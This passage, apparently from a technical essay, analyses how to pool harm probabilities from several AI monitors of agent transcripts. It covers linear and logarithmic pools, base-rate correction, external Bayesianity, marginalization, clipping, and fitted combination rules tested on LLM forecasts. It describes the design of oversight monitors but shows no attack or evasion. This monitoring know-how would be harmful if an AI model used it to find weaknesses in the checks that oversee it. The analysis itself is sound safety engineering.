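The correction can also change which transcripts a reviewer reads. In the earlier example, the two monitors gave the first transcript probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3, and both gave the second 0.7, so the linear pool puts the second one higher. If the operator first corrects each monitor for the 1.8% base rate, the linear pool is 0.326 for the first transcript and 0.041 for the second, which reverses the order. The logarithmic pool puts the first transcript higher both times, because a new base rate adds the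 same constant to every transcript's pooled log-odds. If the reviewer has time for a fixed number of transcripts, the base rate doesn't affect which ones the logarithmic pool selects.

This works only if all the monitors' reports are based on the same old base rate. If the developer tuned A on a balanced set and B on one with 10% harmful transcripts, the two monitors need different correction factors, and the operator has to correct each before pooling. An LLM judge's probability may not be based on any definite base rate. Telling the judge in its prompt that 1.8% of transcripts are harmful won't necessarily change its odds by the right factor, so it is safer to measure its calibration on labelled transcripts and correct its odds outside the model.

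### When the weights sum to more than one

The proof works only if the weights sum to one. If they sum to W, the exponent on l_j is W, so evidence that reaches every monitor before pooling counts W times.

Suppose a developer gives the monitors that report 0.9 and 0.1 a weight of 1 each, so that the pool multiplies their odds. If the developer pools first, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, and updating on the log entry raises them to 4, a probability of 0.80. If the monitors update first, their odds become 36 and 4/9, and the pool counts the log entry twice, giving odds of 16, a probability of 0.94.

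The error is much larger for a base-rate correction with three monitors. With a weight of 1 each, the odds of A, B and C multiply to 0.276. Applying the correction factor of 0.0183 once, after pooling, gives a probability of 0.5%. Correcting each monitor first applies the factor three times and gives about 2 in a million. Weights that sum to more than one are a common way to extremize a pool, and a developer who uses them should apply shared evidence and base-rate corrections once, after pooling.

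Evidence that rules categories out completely is an exception. Its likelihoods are 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Dietrich shows that if a group only ever learns shared facts of this kind, any nonnegative weights work as long as at least one is positive.

### Shared evidence that monitors read differently

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that every member sees and interprets in the same way. In *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, Petersen (2008) doubts that requiring the same interpretation is as natural as it seems. In an example Petersen takes from Döring, one person is almost sure that a shirt is blue and another is almost sure that it isn't. Both glimpse it under neon light, and to both it looks bluish-green. This same experience makes the first person less confident that the shirt is blue and the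 second more confident.

Monitors could behave the same way. A mildly suspicious log entry might lower the probability reported by a monitor that had expected something worse and raise the probability reported by one that had expected nothing suspicious. Wagner would reply that these monitors haven't learned the same thing. That would preserve the theorem, but the operator would still have to deal with monitors that respond to the same entry in opposite directions.

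Disagreement about the strength of the evidence has a limited effect under the logarithmic pool, because the pooled odds are multiplied by the weighted geometric mean of the strengths that the monitors assign. If one of two equally weighted monitors treats the log entry as 4 to 1 evidence of harm and the other treats it as irrelevant, pooled odds of 1 become √(4 × 1) = 2, a probability of 0.67. The operator would get the same result by pooling first and treating the entry as 2 to 1 evidence. Alternatively, the operator can estimate the entry's strength from past cases and use that figure for every monitor, which guarantees the shared evidence strength that external Bayesianity requires.

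Counting the same evidence twice is a separate hazard. Petersen recounts Garber's objection that someone who applied the same factor at every glance would become certain just by looking repeatedly. Wagner answers that repeated glances provide no new information, so their factor is 1. If the monitors have already read the log entry, an operator who multiplies the pooled odds by 4 again will report 0.94 instead of the correct 0.80.

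### Should a monitor that predicted the evidence gain weight?

A harder objection is that evidence about the transcript is also evidence about the monitors. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the monitor at 0.9 assigned the log entry a probability of 0.74 before it appeared, and the monitor at 0.1 assigned it 0.26. If exactly one monitor is right and both started with equal weights, Bayes' rule raises the first monitor's weight to 0.74 and lowers the second's to 0.26.

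With these new weights, the linear pool of the updated reports is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80, the same as pooling first and then updating. In general, updating a linear pool gives a linear pool of the updated reports, with each weight multiplied by r_i and rescaled. So the linear pool fails external Bayesianity only because the definition keeps the weights fixed. Fixed weights are a mistake for someone who thinks that one monitor is right but doesn't know which, so for them the failure is not an argument against the linear pool.

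With the logarithmic pool, by contrast, the order of updating and pooling matters when the weights change. If the operator moves the weights to 0.74 and 0.26 after the log entry, pooling the updated reports gives 0.92 instead of 0.80.

One reply is that a single log entry should hardly change anyone's view of a monitor. The weights moved so far here only because the calculation assumes that one monitor is exactly right. An operator who has set the weights from thousands of labelled transcripts can keep them fixed within a case and revise them between cases. Carvalho and colleagues give a more formal reply, which treats the weights of the logarithmic pool as unknown, puts a probability distribution over them and updates it along with everything else. The pool is still externally Bayesian for any given set of weights, and weights that made the observed data more probable become more probable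 themselves. They warn that the data may not be enough to determine the weights.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana avoid choosing weights by keeping every linear pool that some set of weights could produce. For the two monitors, these pools cover the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Updating on the log entry changes the range to 0.308 to 0.973, whether the update comes before or after pooling. A range can include values on both sides of the alarm threshold, as this one does when the threshold is 0.7, so the operator needs a further rule for deciding whether to call a reviewer.

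### Evidence that only one monitor has

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that linear and logarithmic pooling are both unsuitable when group members hold private information. Suppose every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all started at 50%, each has found evidence for it, and the group should be more than 70% confident. If they all started at 90%, each has found evidence against it, and the group should be less than 70% confident. Both pools return 70% in either case because they use only the final probabilities.

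Dietrich calculates how much the starting point matters for two members with independent evidence. If both end at 0.75, the group's probability should be:

| Shared starting probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's probability | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The argument assumes that each member updates by Bayes' rule and that the members' evidence is independent given the truth. The group must also want to use everyone's evidence and accept each member's interpretation of their own. Under these assumptions, the group should multiply the strengths of all the evidence, as the product rule does. Members only have to report their probabilities before and after updating, without describing what they saw.

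The logarithmic pool dilutes private evidence, counting it only in proportion to the weight of the monitor that saw it. Suppose only the monitor at 0.9 sees the log entry. Its odds rise from 9 to 36, the other monitor's stay at 1/9, and the pooled odds are √(36/9) = 2, a probability of 0.67. Pooling first and then using the entry in full would have given 0.80. Each weight would have to be 1 for private evidence to count in full, but the weights have to sum to 1 for shared evidence to count only once. Dietrich proved in the 2019 paper that no rule based only on the members' current probabilities can handle both kinds of graded evidence correctly.

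The conflict disappears if the rule also uses the starting probabilities. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich uses an externally Bayesian pool, such as the logarithmic one, to combine the starting probabilities, and then multiplies in the strength of each member's private evidence. If the monitors start at 0.9 and 0.1 and only the first sees the log entry, their logarithmic pool is 0.5 and the entry raises it to 0.8. If both see the entry, it belongs in the starting probabilities, which become 0.973 and 0.308, and their logarithmic pool is again 0.8.

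The choice of pooling rule for monitors depends on what each one reads. Dietrich and List recommend geometric (logarithmic) pooling for opinions based on shared information and multiplicative pooling for opinions based on private information. Three language models that read the same transcript have the same evidence but interpret it differently, which favours logarithmic pooling. A monitor that reads the agent's messages and another that reads only its network traffic each have evidence the other lacks, which favours multiplicative pooling if their evidence is independent.

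A related problem is that the result can depend on the order in which an operator consults the monitors. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider someone who revises an opinion after hearing from each peer and updates other beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning. They show that, among the standard rules, only a multiplicative one makes the order of the peers irrelevant. Repeated averaging gives the most weight to the last peer. If an operator averages the log-odds of A and B and then averages the result with C's, the final probability is 0.21. Averaging C and B first and then adding A gives 0.56. On a single question, the operator can avoid this by waiting for all three reports and pooling them at once.

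## Marginalization: merging categories before or after pooling

Monitors often use finer categories than the operator's decision needs. A monitor might divide its probability between benign work, cyber misuse and fraud, while the decision to call a reviewer depends only on the total probability of cyber misuse or fraud. The operator can add each monitor's probabilities for cyber misuse and fraud and then pool the totals, or pool all three categories and then add. A pooling rule has the marginalization property if both orders always give the same answer, which is true of the linear pool but not the logarithmic pool.

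### Two monitors that agree about harm but not about its kind

Suppose two equally weighted monitors both give harm a probability of 0.5, but one suspects cyber misuse and the other suspects fraud.

| | Benign | Cyber | Fraud | Cyber + fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second monitor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

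If the operator merges cyber misuse and fraud before pooling, both monitors give harm a probability of 0.5, and both pools return 0.5. If the operator merges them after pooling, the linear pool still gives 0.5, because adding and averaging can be done in either order. The logarithmic pool has geometric means of 0.5 for benign and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for each kind of harm. The two kinds of harm therefore total 0.4 instead of 0.5, and normalizing gives a pooled probability of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.444.

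The size of the drop depends only on how much the monitors disagree about the kind of harm. Let r_ij be the share of monitor i's harm probability that it gives to kind j. Then

pooled odds of harm, merging last = pooled odds of harm, merging first × S, where S = Σ_j Π_i r_ij^(w_i)

S is a sum of weighted geometric means of distributions, like Z in the definition of the logarithmic pool, so it is at most one. It equals one only if all the monitors with positive weight divide harm in the same proportions. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 for one monitor and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other, so S = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This lowers the odds from 1 to 0.8, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.444.

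The drop can prevent an alarm that every monitor would have raised on its own. If two monitors report (0.4, 0.54, 0.06) and (0.4, 0.06, 0.54), where the last two categories are kinds of harm, each gives harm a total probability of 0.6. The logarithmic pool over the three categories gives harm 0.474, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.5. The drop was much larger in the earlier example, where two monitors had each nearly ruled out a different kind of fault. Both gave a probability of 0.50 that some fault was present, and the logarithmic pool gave 0.054.

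### The category list as a hidden setting

Developers can usually split or merge a monitor's categories by editing its prompt. Under the logarithmic pool, such an edit can change the pooled probability of harm even if each monitor's own probability of harm stays the same. Suppose the developer also splits benign work into "careful" and "careless". One monitor divides its 0.5 into 0.4 for careful and 0.1 for careless, and the other assigns 0.1 to careful and 0.4 to careless.

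| Categories | Linear pool for harm | Logarithmic pool for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign, cyber, fraud | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| Careful, careless, harmful | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| Careful, careless, cyber, fraud | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Splitting the harm category can lower the pooled probability of harm but cannot raise it. The reverse is true of splitting the benign category. A team that adds ten detailed harm categories to help reviewers but keeps one benign category may therefore make its alarm less sensitive without noticing.

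Elkin and Pettigrew's definition of geometric (logarithmic) pooling starts by fixing a partition, a list of exclusive categories that covers every possibility. In their example, two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The pooled probability of "no rain" is 0.5 if the categories are "rain" and "no rain", but about 0.515 if "rain" is split into "heavy rain" and "light rain". So logarithmic pooling doesn't always preserve agreement about a single category, and the pooled probability can fall outside the range of the members' probabilities. It does preserve agreement when the members agree on the probability of every category.

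The simplest remedy is to merge categories before pooling, keeping only the distinctions that matter to the decision. An operator who also wants to know the kind of harm can pool in two stages, first pooling the probabilities of harmful and benign, then the shares of cyber misuse and fraud within harm. For the two monitors, two-stage logarithmic pooling gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Evidence that bears only on whether the work is harmful, including a change in the overall base rate of harm, still gives the same result whether it is applied before or after pooling, but evidence that separates cyber misuse from fraud may not.

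### Why the property forces a linear pool

McConway (1981) proved in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools* that, with three or more outcomes, any pooling rule with the marginalization property must be a linear pool. The proof starts from the idea that a category's pooled probability may depend only on the probabilities the members assign to it.

Let x_i be the probability that monitor i gives to cyber misuse. Merging benign work and fraud into "anything else" leaves each monitor with two probabilities, x_i and 1 − x_i. Under the marginalization property, this merger can't change the pooled probability of cyber misuse, so that probability must depend only on the x_i, not on how each monitor divides the rest between benign work and fraud. Elkin and Pettigrew call this condition eventwise independence, and it is equivalent to the marginalization property.

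Now let y_i be monitor i's probability of fraud. Write C(x) for the pooled probability of cyber misuse, F(y) for that of fraud and H(x + y) for that of harm, where x and y are the lists of all the monitors' probabilities. Because pooled probabilities must add up,

H(x + y) = C(x) + F(y)

Suppose that a category to which every monitor gives zero also gets a pooled probability of zero. Setting every y_i to zero shows that H and C are the same function, and setting every x_i to zero shows that H and F are the same. Therefore

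H(x + y) = H(x) + H(y)

The only functions with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy this equation are weighted sums, H(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_m x_m, with nonnegative weights. If every monitor assigns harm a probability of 1, the pool must too, so the weights sum to 1 and H is the linear pool.

The third category is essential because with only two, x and y always sum to one and the equation constrains very little. The only possible merge then combines both categories, which gives a probability of 1 under any rule. The logarithmic pool and the median therefore have the marginalization property on a single yes/no question.

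The assumption about zeros excludes generalized linear pools, which give some weight to a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the members. Koliander and colleagues show, for continuous distributions, that the marginalization property by itself allows these pools. Requiring the pool to preserve complete agreement, instead of unanimous zeros, would also exclude them. Generalized pools could still be useful for monitoring. Suppose an operator gives 80% of the weight to the linear pool and 20% to base rates of 0.98 for benign work, 0.01 for cyber misuse and 0.01 for fraud. The pooled probability of harm is 0.404 whether the operator merges the harm categories before or after pooling.

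The weights also have to stay fixed. If an operator gives more weight to whichever monitor has the more concentrated distribution, merging categories can change the weights and therefore the answer, even though each pooled probability is still an average.

The 2026 paper on wagering by Luo and colleagues states that the logarithmic pool "satisfies marginalization consistency", which contradicts McConway's theorem. The claim holds for two outcomes, but the paper defines the pool for any number of outcomes, and the drop from 0.5 to 0.444 is a counterexample with three. The paper cites Genest's characterization theorem, which is about external Bayesianity. The paper's main incentive theorems, which concern how models choose their predictions and wagers, don't depend on marginalization consistency, so the mistake doesn't affect them. But a developer who relied on the claim when merging answer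 categories could get inconsistent results.

### The conflict with external Bayesianity

The linear pool has the marginalization property, and the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions*, showed that a rule with both properties ignores all but one of the opinions. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give the full statement that no pooling rule can have the marginalization property, be externally Bayesian, preserve complete agreement and avoid always copying the same member. Like McConway's theorem, this result requires at least three outcomes.

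The condition about agreement excludes only the degenerate case where a rule always gives the same category a probability of 1, regardless of the monitors' outputs. Merging categories or adding evidence would not change that probability.

The conflict follows from McConway's theorem, which leaves only linear pools. Bayes' rule reweights the members of a linear pool, so the weights stay the same for all possible reports and evidence only if one member already has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem by Madansky that lists the exceptions for two members. If both have some weight, updating before pooling gives a hypothesis the same probability as updating after pooling only when the members agree on how likely the evidence was or on how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

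The two monitors illustrate both properties. Suppose an investigator rules out fraud by establishing that no money or goods could have changed hands. The operator can then remove fraud from each monitor's report before pooling or from the pooled report afterwards.

| | Harm, merging first | Harm, merging last | Cyber, ruling out fraud first | Cyber, ruling out fraud last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.333 |
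| Logarithmic pool | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Copying the first monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Copying one monitor is the only method that gives matching results in both tests, but it ignores the other monitor. On a single yes/no question, however, the logarithmic pool also gives matching results in both, so it suits an operator who needs only one probability of harm and asks each monitor for only that.

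### Should disagreement about the kind of harm lower the chance of harm?

Elkin and Pettigrew defend eventwise independence with an example of two unrelated questions, whether a coin lands heads and whether the global average temperature sets a record. A group's probability for heads shouldn't depend on its members' views about the temperature. For monitors, the property also means that changes to the category list can't affect whether an alarm is raised, as long as each monitor's total probability of harm stays the same.

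Cyber misuse and fraud are related, because they are two ways for the same transcript to be harmful. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1985 that merging first throws information away. The full reports usually can't be recovered from the merged probabilities. A rule with the marginalization property can't use the extra detail in the full reports, even when it matters.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) illustrates Lindley's point with a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors, and to test their judgement he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first is certain that Nixon isn't and gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85. The second is certain that Nixon is and gives New Jersey 0.9. Someone who sees only the probabilities for the two states might weight the professors equally,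 while someone who sees the full reports would probably ignore the second. The paper concedes that the second professor might still be reliable about where Nixon lives, since believers in extraterrestrials might be good at tracking celebrities they suspect.

This example is an argument against fixed weights more than against averaging. A developer could apply the same idea by including a harm category that can't apply, such as physical assault by an agent that only edits files. A monitor that gives this category a high probability is malfunctioning and should get less weight, but merging all the harm categories before pooling would hide the fault.

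A Bayesian calculation supports Lindley's argument without changing any weights. Suppose each category starts at 1/3, and the two monitors update correctly on evidence that is independent given the true category and report the probabilities in the first table. The product rule multiplies their probabilities to get 0.25 for benign work and 0.04 for each kind of harm, so the probability of harm is 0.08/0.33 = 0.24. An operator who merges the harm categories first sees a starting probability of 2/3 for harm and two reports of 0.5. Each monitor has halved the odds of harm, from 2 down to 1, so the product rule applied to the merged reports gives odds of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5, or a probability of 0.33. The full reports justify a lower probability because each kind of harm has a monitor with strong evidence against it. Correct Bayesian pooling therefore lacks the marginalization property in this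 case.

The calculation depends on the monitors having separate evidence about the kind of harm. Monitors that read the same transcript may disagree only about what to call the harm. For example, if an agent writes a fake bank login page, one monitor might label it cyber misuse and another fraud. Their disagreement is no reason to think the page harmless, so the logarithmic pool's drop from 0.5 to 0.444 is an artefact of the categories. Merging first seems the safer default for LLM monitors whose categories overlap like this. If each monitor has reliable evidence that rules out particular kinds of harm, the operator should keep the categories separate.

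Some statisticians doubt that either property is a fair test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) summarizes an objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief, so it doesn't have to behave like one. This weakens the argument that rationality requires these properties. An operator still has a practical reason to want them, because two engineers who apply the same steps to the same reports in different orders could otherwise make different decisions about the same transcript.

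### How Elkin and Pettigrew weigh the properties

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling rule suits every purpose, and that an impossibility theorem is worrying only to the extent that its conditions are plausible. They are more willing to give up external Bayesianity than marginalization, the two properties in Genest's conflict, because they think a member who predicted the evidence should gain weight.

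Linear pooling can create correlations that are absent from every member's forecast. Suppose one monitor gives a data leak and a cost overrun probabilities of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both treat the events as independent. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each event 0.5 but gives both together (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, whereas independence would imply 0.25. The logarithmic pool over the four combinations of outcomes gives both together 0.25.

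Pennock and Wellman show that the logarithmic pool always preserves independence when there are only two events, but can lose it when a third event depends on both. This loss is a failure of marginalization, because pooling only the first two events would have kept them independent. Elkin and Pettigrew find that neither linear nor logarithmic pooling preserves every independence that the members agree on, unless one member has all the weight.

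Whether the linear pool's correlation is a mistake depends on why the monitors disagree. If exactly one monitor is right and the operator doesn't know which, finding the data leak is evidence for the monitor that gave both problems a high probability, so the chance of a cost overrun should rise from 0.5 to 0.82. If both monitors are partly right about each event, the leak may not be evidence about the overrun at all, and an operator who raises the estimate to 0.82 may look for a problem that is no more likely than before.

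## When adding outputs gives impossible or inconsistent results

A common mistake about the linear pool is to think that it can return a probability above 1 or below 0. Its weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the result always lies between the lowest and the highest of the members' probabilities. Impossible values come from rules that resemble a linear pool but have other weights, usually because a developer fitted them to past cases without restrictions. (Averaging can be inconsistent in other ways, for instance when averaged win probabilities fit no reward scale.)

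### How a weighted sum leaves the range

Suppose a developer runs a regression of past outcomes on the monitors' probabilities. The result is a rule of the form

q = c + w_1 p_1 + … + w_m p_m

where c is a constant. The highest possible q is c plus the sum of the positive weights, which occurs when the monitors with positive weights report 1 and the rest report 0. The lowest is c plus the sum of the negative weights. The rule is safe for all reports only if the highest value is at most 1 and the lowest is at least 0.

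| Weights | Reports | Weighted sum | Same weights on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 1.3 and −0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, plus a constant of 0.1 | 0.95 and 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the weights sum to 1.4. In the second, they sum to 1, but one is negative, so the result is 0.13 − 0.27 = −0.14. The last column stays in range because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and any finite sum converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

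A result within the range can still be strange, because a negative weight makes the combined probability fall when a monitor's probability of harm rises. With weights of 1.3 and −0.3 on the log-odds, raising the second monitor's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the combined probability from 0.03 to 0.01.

Regressions produce such weights most easily when two members are nearly identical. A fit might give them weights of 5 and −4, which is harmless when both output 0.6, because the weighted sum is also 0.6. But if they output 0.65 and 0.55, the weighted sum is 1.05.

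Vanderheyden and Priestley (2018), in *Logistic Ensemble Models*, avoided the problem by requiring nonnegative weights that sum to one, a restriction they took from Leo Breiman. They combined 160 models that predict whether a business will default on its credit. Lenders must be able to explain such scores, and better credit behaviour must never lower a score. Only 22 models received positive weights. The restriction also guarantees that, on the data used for fitting, the combination's squared error is no higher than the best single model's, because the fit could give that model all the weight, but this guarantee does not extend to new data.

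### What clipping costs

The usual fix is clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping such a value always improves its Brier score. If the sum is 1.20, clipping it to 1 lowers the penalty from 0.04 to 0 when the transcript is harmful and from 1.44 to 1 when it is harmless.

One cost is that clipping creates ties among the most suspicious transcripts. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6:

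| Reports | Weighted sum | After clipping | Same weights on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.998 |

A reviewer with time to read only one transcript can't tell from the clipped values which one to choose, even though both monitors scored the third as more suspicious than the first.

Clipping also creates false certainty. If a transcript with a clipped value of 1 turns out to be harmless, its log score is infinite, and so is the average over the whole dataset. A developer can clip to 0.999 instead, which limits the penalty to 6.9, but this limit is arbitrary and the ties remain.

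Even a true linear pool can need clipping to keep the log score finite, because its members' outputs may all be 0 or all be 1. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) averaged LLM forecasts with weights that sum to one, then clipped the results to between 0.05 and 0.95. This caps the log score at 3.0, and they report that their results were qualitatively the same without clipping. Those limits would work poorly for a monitor of rare harms. If 1.8% of transcripts are harmful, a floor of 0.05 is above the base rate, and most transcripts would probably be tied at the floor.

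### Sums that answer a different question

The capped sum, min(1, p_1 + p_2), is the upper limit on the probability that at least one of two events happens. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) matches combination rules to the situations in which each is correct. If one monitor gives a data leak a probability of 0.3 and another gives a cost overrun 0.4, the probability that at least one of them happens is between 0.4 and 0.7. It is 0.4 if a leak never happens without an overrun, 0.7 if the two never happen together, and 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58 if they are independent. This limit doesn't apply to two opinions on the same event. If two monitors each give a leak a probability of 0.5, the capped sum is 1, but their opinions don't make the leak certain.

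Plain addition can also give unreasonable results that stay within the allowed range. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, rated evidence from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). Two pieces of supporting evidence with strengths x and y combined to x + y − xy, so ten pieces of strength 0.5 gave 0.999. The original rule added opposing evidence directly to this total, so a single piece of strength −0.5 reduced it to 0.499, about what one supporting piece would have given alone. As Tammet and colleagues recount, one moderate objection could cancel any number of confirmations. A later version divided the sum by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, ignoring signs. This gives 0.499/0.5 = 0.998, the same as nine supporting pieces, so the objection cancels only one confirmation.

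The later rule is addition on a different scale: the strengths add once each strength x is converted to −ln(1−x), with a minus sign for opposing evidence. Converting probabilities to log-odds likewise lets them be combined by addition.

### Geometric means without the last step

The logarithmic pool can also give inconsistent probabilities if a developer forgets to normalize it. Suppose two monitors give harm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean for harm is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and for no harm it is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. These add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Dividing each by 0.6 gives the correct pooled probability, 0.5.

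This error is easier to miss than a probability of 1.20, because 0.3 looks like an ordinary probability. It can also prevent an alarm. For reports of 0.9 and 0.25, the unnormalized geometric mean is 0.47 for harm and 0.27 for no harm, so harm falls below a threshold of 0.5. Normalizing raises harm to 0.63, which is above the threshold.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores language models and people on questions about future events, includes both a "geometric mean" and a "geometric mean of log odds" of nine LLM forecasts among its baselines. The two would be identical for yes/no questions if the geometric mean were normalized, so it presumably was not. Without normalization, the pooled probabilities of yes and no can sum to less than 1. The harmonic mean, another common baseline, has the same problem. If the reported probabilities of harm are 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.18 to harm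 and 0.18 to no harm, for a total of 0.36.

### Seventy LLM forecasters in pairs

The largest comparison of fitted rules for LLM forecasts favours adding probabilities. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker forecasters could together match a stronger one. They took the forecasts of 70 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, from ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score on the test half of the questions and formed every possible pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

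For each pair, they fitted two rules on the training half by minimizing the Brier score. The first takes a weighted sum of the two probabilities, with nonnegative weights, and caps it at 1. They call this learned linear pooling, although the weights needn't sum to 1. The second takes a weighted sum of the two log-odds, also with nonnegative weights, and has no constant term.

| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest single model | Groups with at least one such pair | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
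|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.10% | 11 of 16 | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.49% | 8 of 16 | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.24% | 8 of 16 | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 4.64% | 8 of 16 | 61.5% |

With equal weights, the choice of pool made little difference. The log-odds average came within 5% of the strongest model's score for 33% of pairs, compared with 31% for the linear average. This is partly because, as Tammet and colleagues prove, both pools of two equally weighted members exceed 0.5 exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The pools therefore always give the same outcome the higher probability and differ only in how high that probability is.

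The gap between the linear and log-odds rules appeared when the weights were learned. It was even wider in a check with at least 4,000 shared questions per group, where the learned linear rule matched or beat the strongest model for 67% of 97 pairs, compared with 15% for the log-odds rule. In one of the original groups, where Claude 3 Opus was the strongest model, the linear rule matched or beat it for 27 of 28 pairs and the log-odds rule for 2. The linear rule scored better than the log-odds rule for every pair in that group.

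### Why a rule that can leave the range still won

The cap at 1 had little to do with the result. Peng and colleagues list the weights of the best linear pair in each group. The weights sum to less than one in 12 of the 16 groups and to no more than about 1.06 in the other four, so letting the sum differ from one mainly scaled the forecasts down.

The best pair in the Claude 3 Opus group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, had linear weights of 0.45 and 0.23 and log-odds weights of 0.40 and 0.41. These weights turn identical forecasts from the two models into quite different results:

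| Both models forecast | Learned linear | Learned log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The linear rule moves every forecast towards "no". The log-odds rule can only move forecasts towards or away from 0.5, and it leaves 0.5 unchanged. If language models tend to overestimate how likely the events in questions are, the linear rule can correct the error but the log-odds rule can't. On this pair, the linear rule had a Brier score of 0.152 and the log-odds rule 0.173, compared with 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus.

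The results by subject support this explanation. On finance questions, the weights of the best linear pairs summed to between 0.54 and 0.82. The linear rule matched or beat the strongest model for 82% of pairs, and the log-odds rule did so for 11%. On politics questions, the weights summed to between 0.81 and 1.00, so there was less scaling, and the rates were much closer, at 22% and 17%. In one finance group, the best linear pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of zero, so it used only one model's forecasts. Multiplying those forecasts by 0.54 gave a Brier score of 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the strongest model in the group. The best log-odds pair scored 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always forecasting 0.5.

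Peng and colleagues tested whether correcting single models would be enough. They recalibrated each weaker model by fitting a slope and a constant to its log-odds. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only 2, so combining two models probably adds something beyond recalibration. The test somewhat favours pairs, though. A group of 18 models has 17 weaker models but 136 pairs of them, so the best pair on the test questions is more likely to have scored well by chance. A log-odds rule with a constant, fitted to the same pairs, would be a better comparison. With a negative constant, it too could move forecasts of 0.5 towards "no".

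The choice of score also helped the linear rule. Neyman and Roughgarden match the linear pool to the Brier score, although their result covers only weights that sum to one. Apart from the cap, fitting linear weights to the Brier score is an ordinary least-squares problem with a single best value that is easy to find, whereas fitting a log-odds rule to the same score can stop at weights that aren't the best. A comparison on the log score, which rewards telling very small probabilities apart, might give a different result.

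The percentages are rough, partly because the same models recur across groups (GPT-4.1 is in 11 of the 16), so the 1,121 pairs are far from independent tests. Some ForecastBench questions also have several related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one, and the main experiment could split these parts between the training and test halves. The linear rule still did better in the finance and politics experiments, which kept such parts together.

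The winning rule for monitors gives inconsistent probabilities. When the weights sum to W, the combined probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" add up to W instead of 1, unless the cap applies. With the weights of 0.45 and 0.23, two monitors that both report 0.5 give 0.34 for "harmful" and 0.34 for "harmless". The answer depends on how the question is worded, so a team that changes its prompt from "Is this harmful?" to "Is this safe?" has to fit the weights again. The log-odds rule without a constant gives the same answer either way. The linear rule also can't return more than 0.68 with these weights, so it would never reach an alarm threshold of 0.7, even if both monitors reported a probability of 1.

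### Fifteen LLMs and a logistic function

Another kind of fitted rule adds probabilities but always gives a result between 0 and 1. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models without web access for probabilities on yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 questions and tested them on 94 later ones, which resolved after every model's training data ended.

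| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

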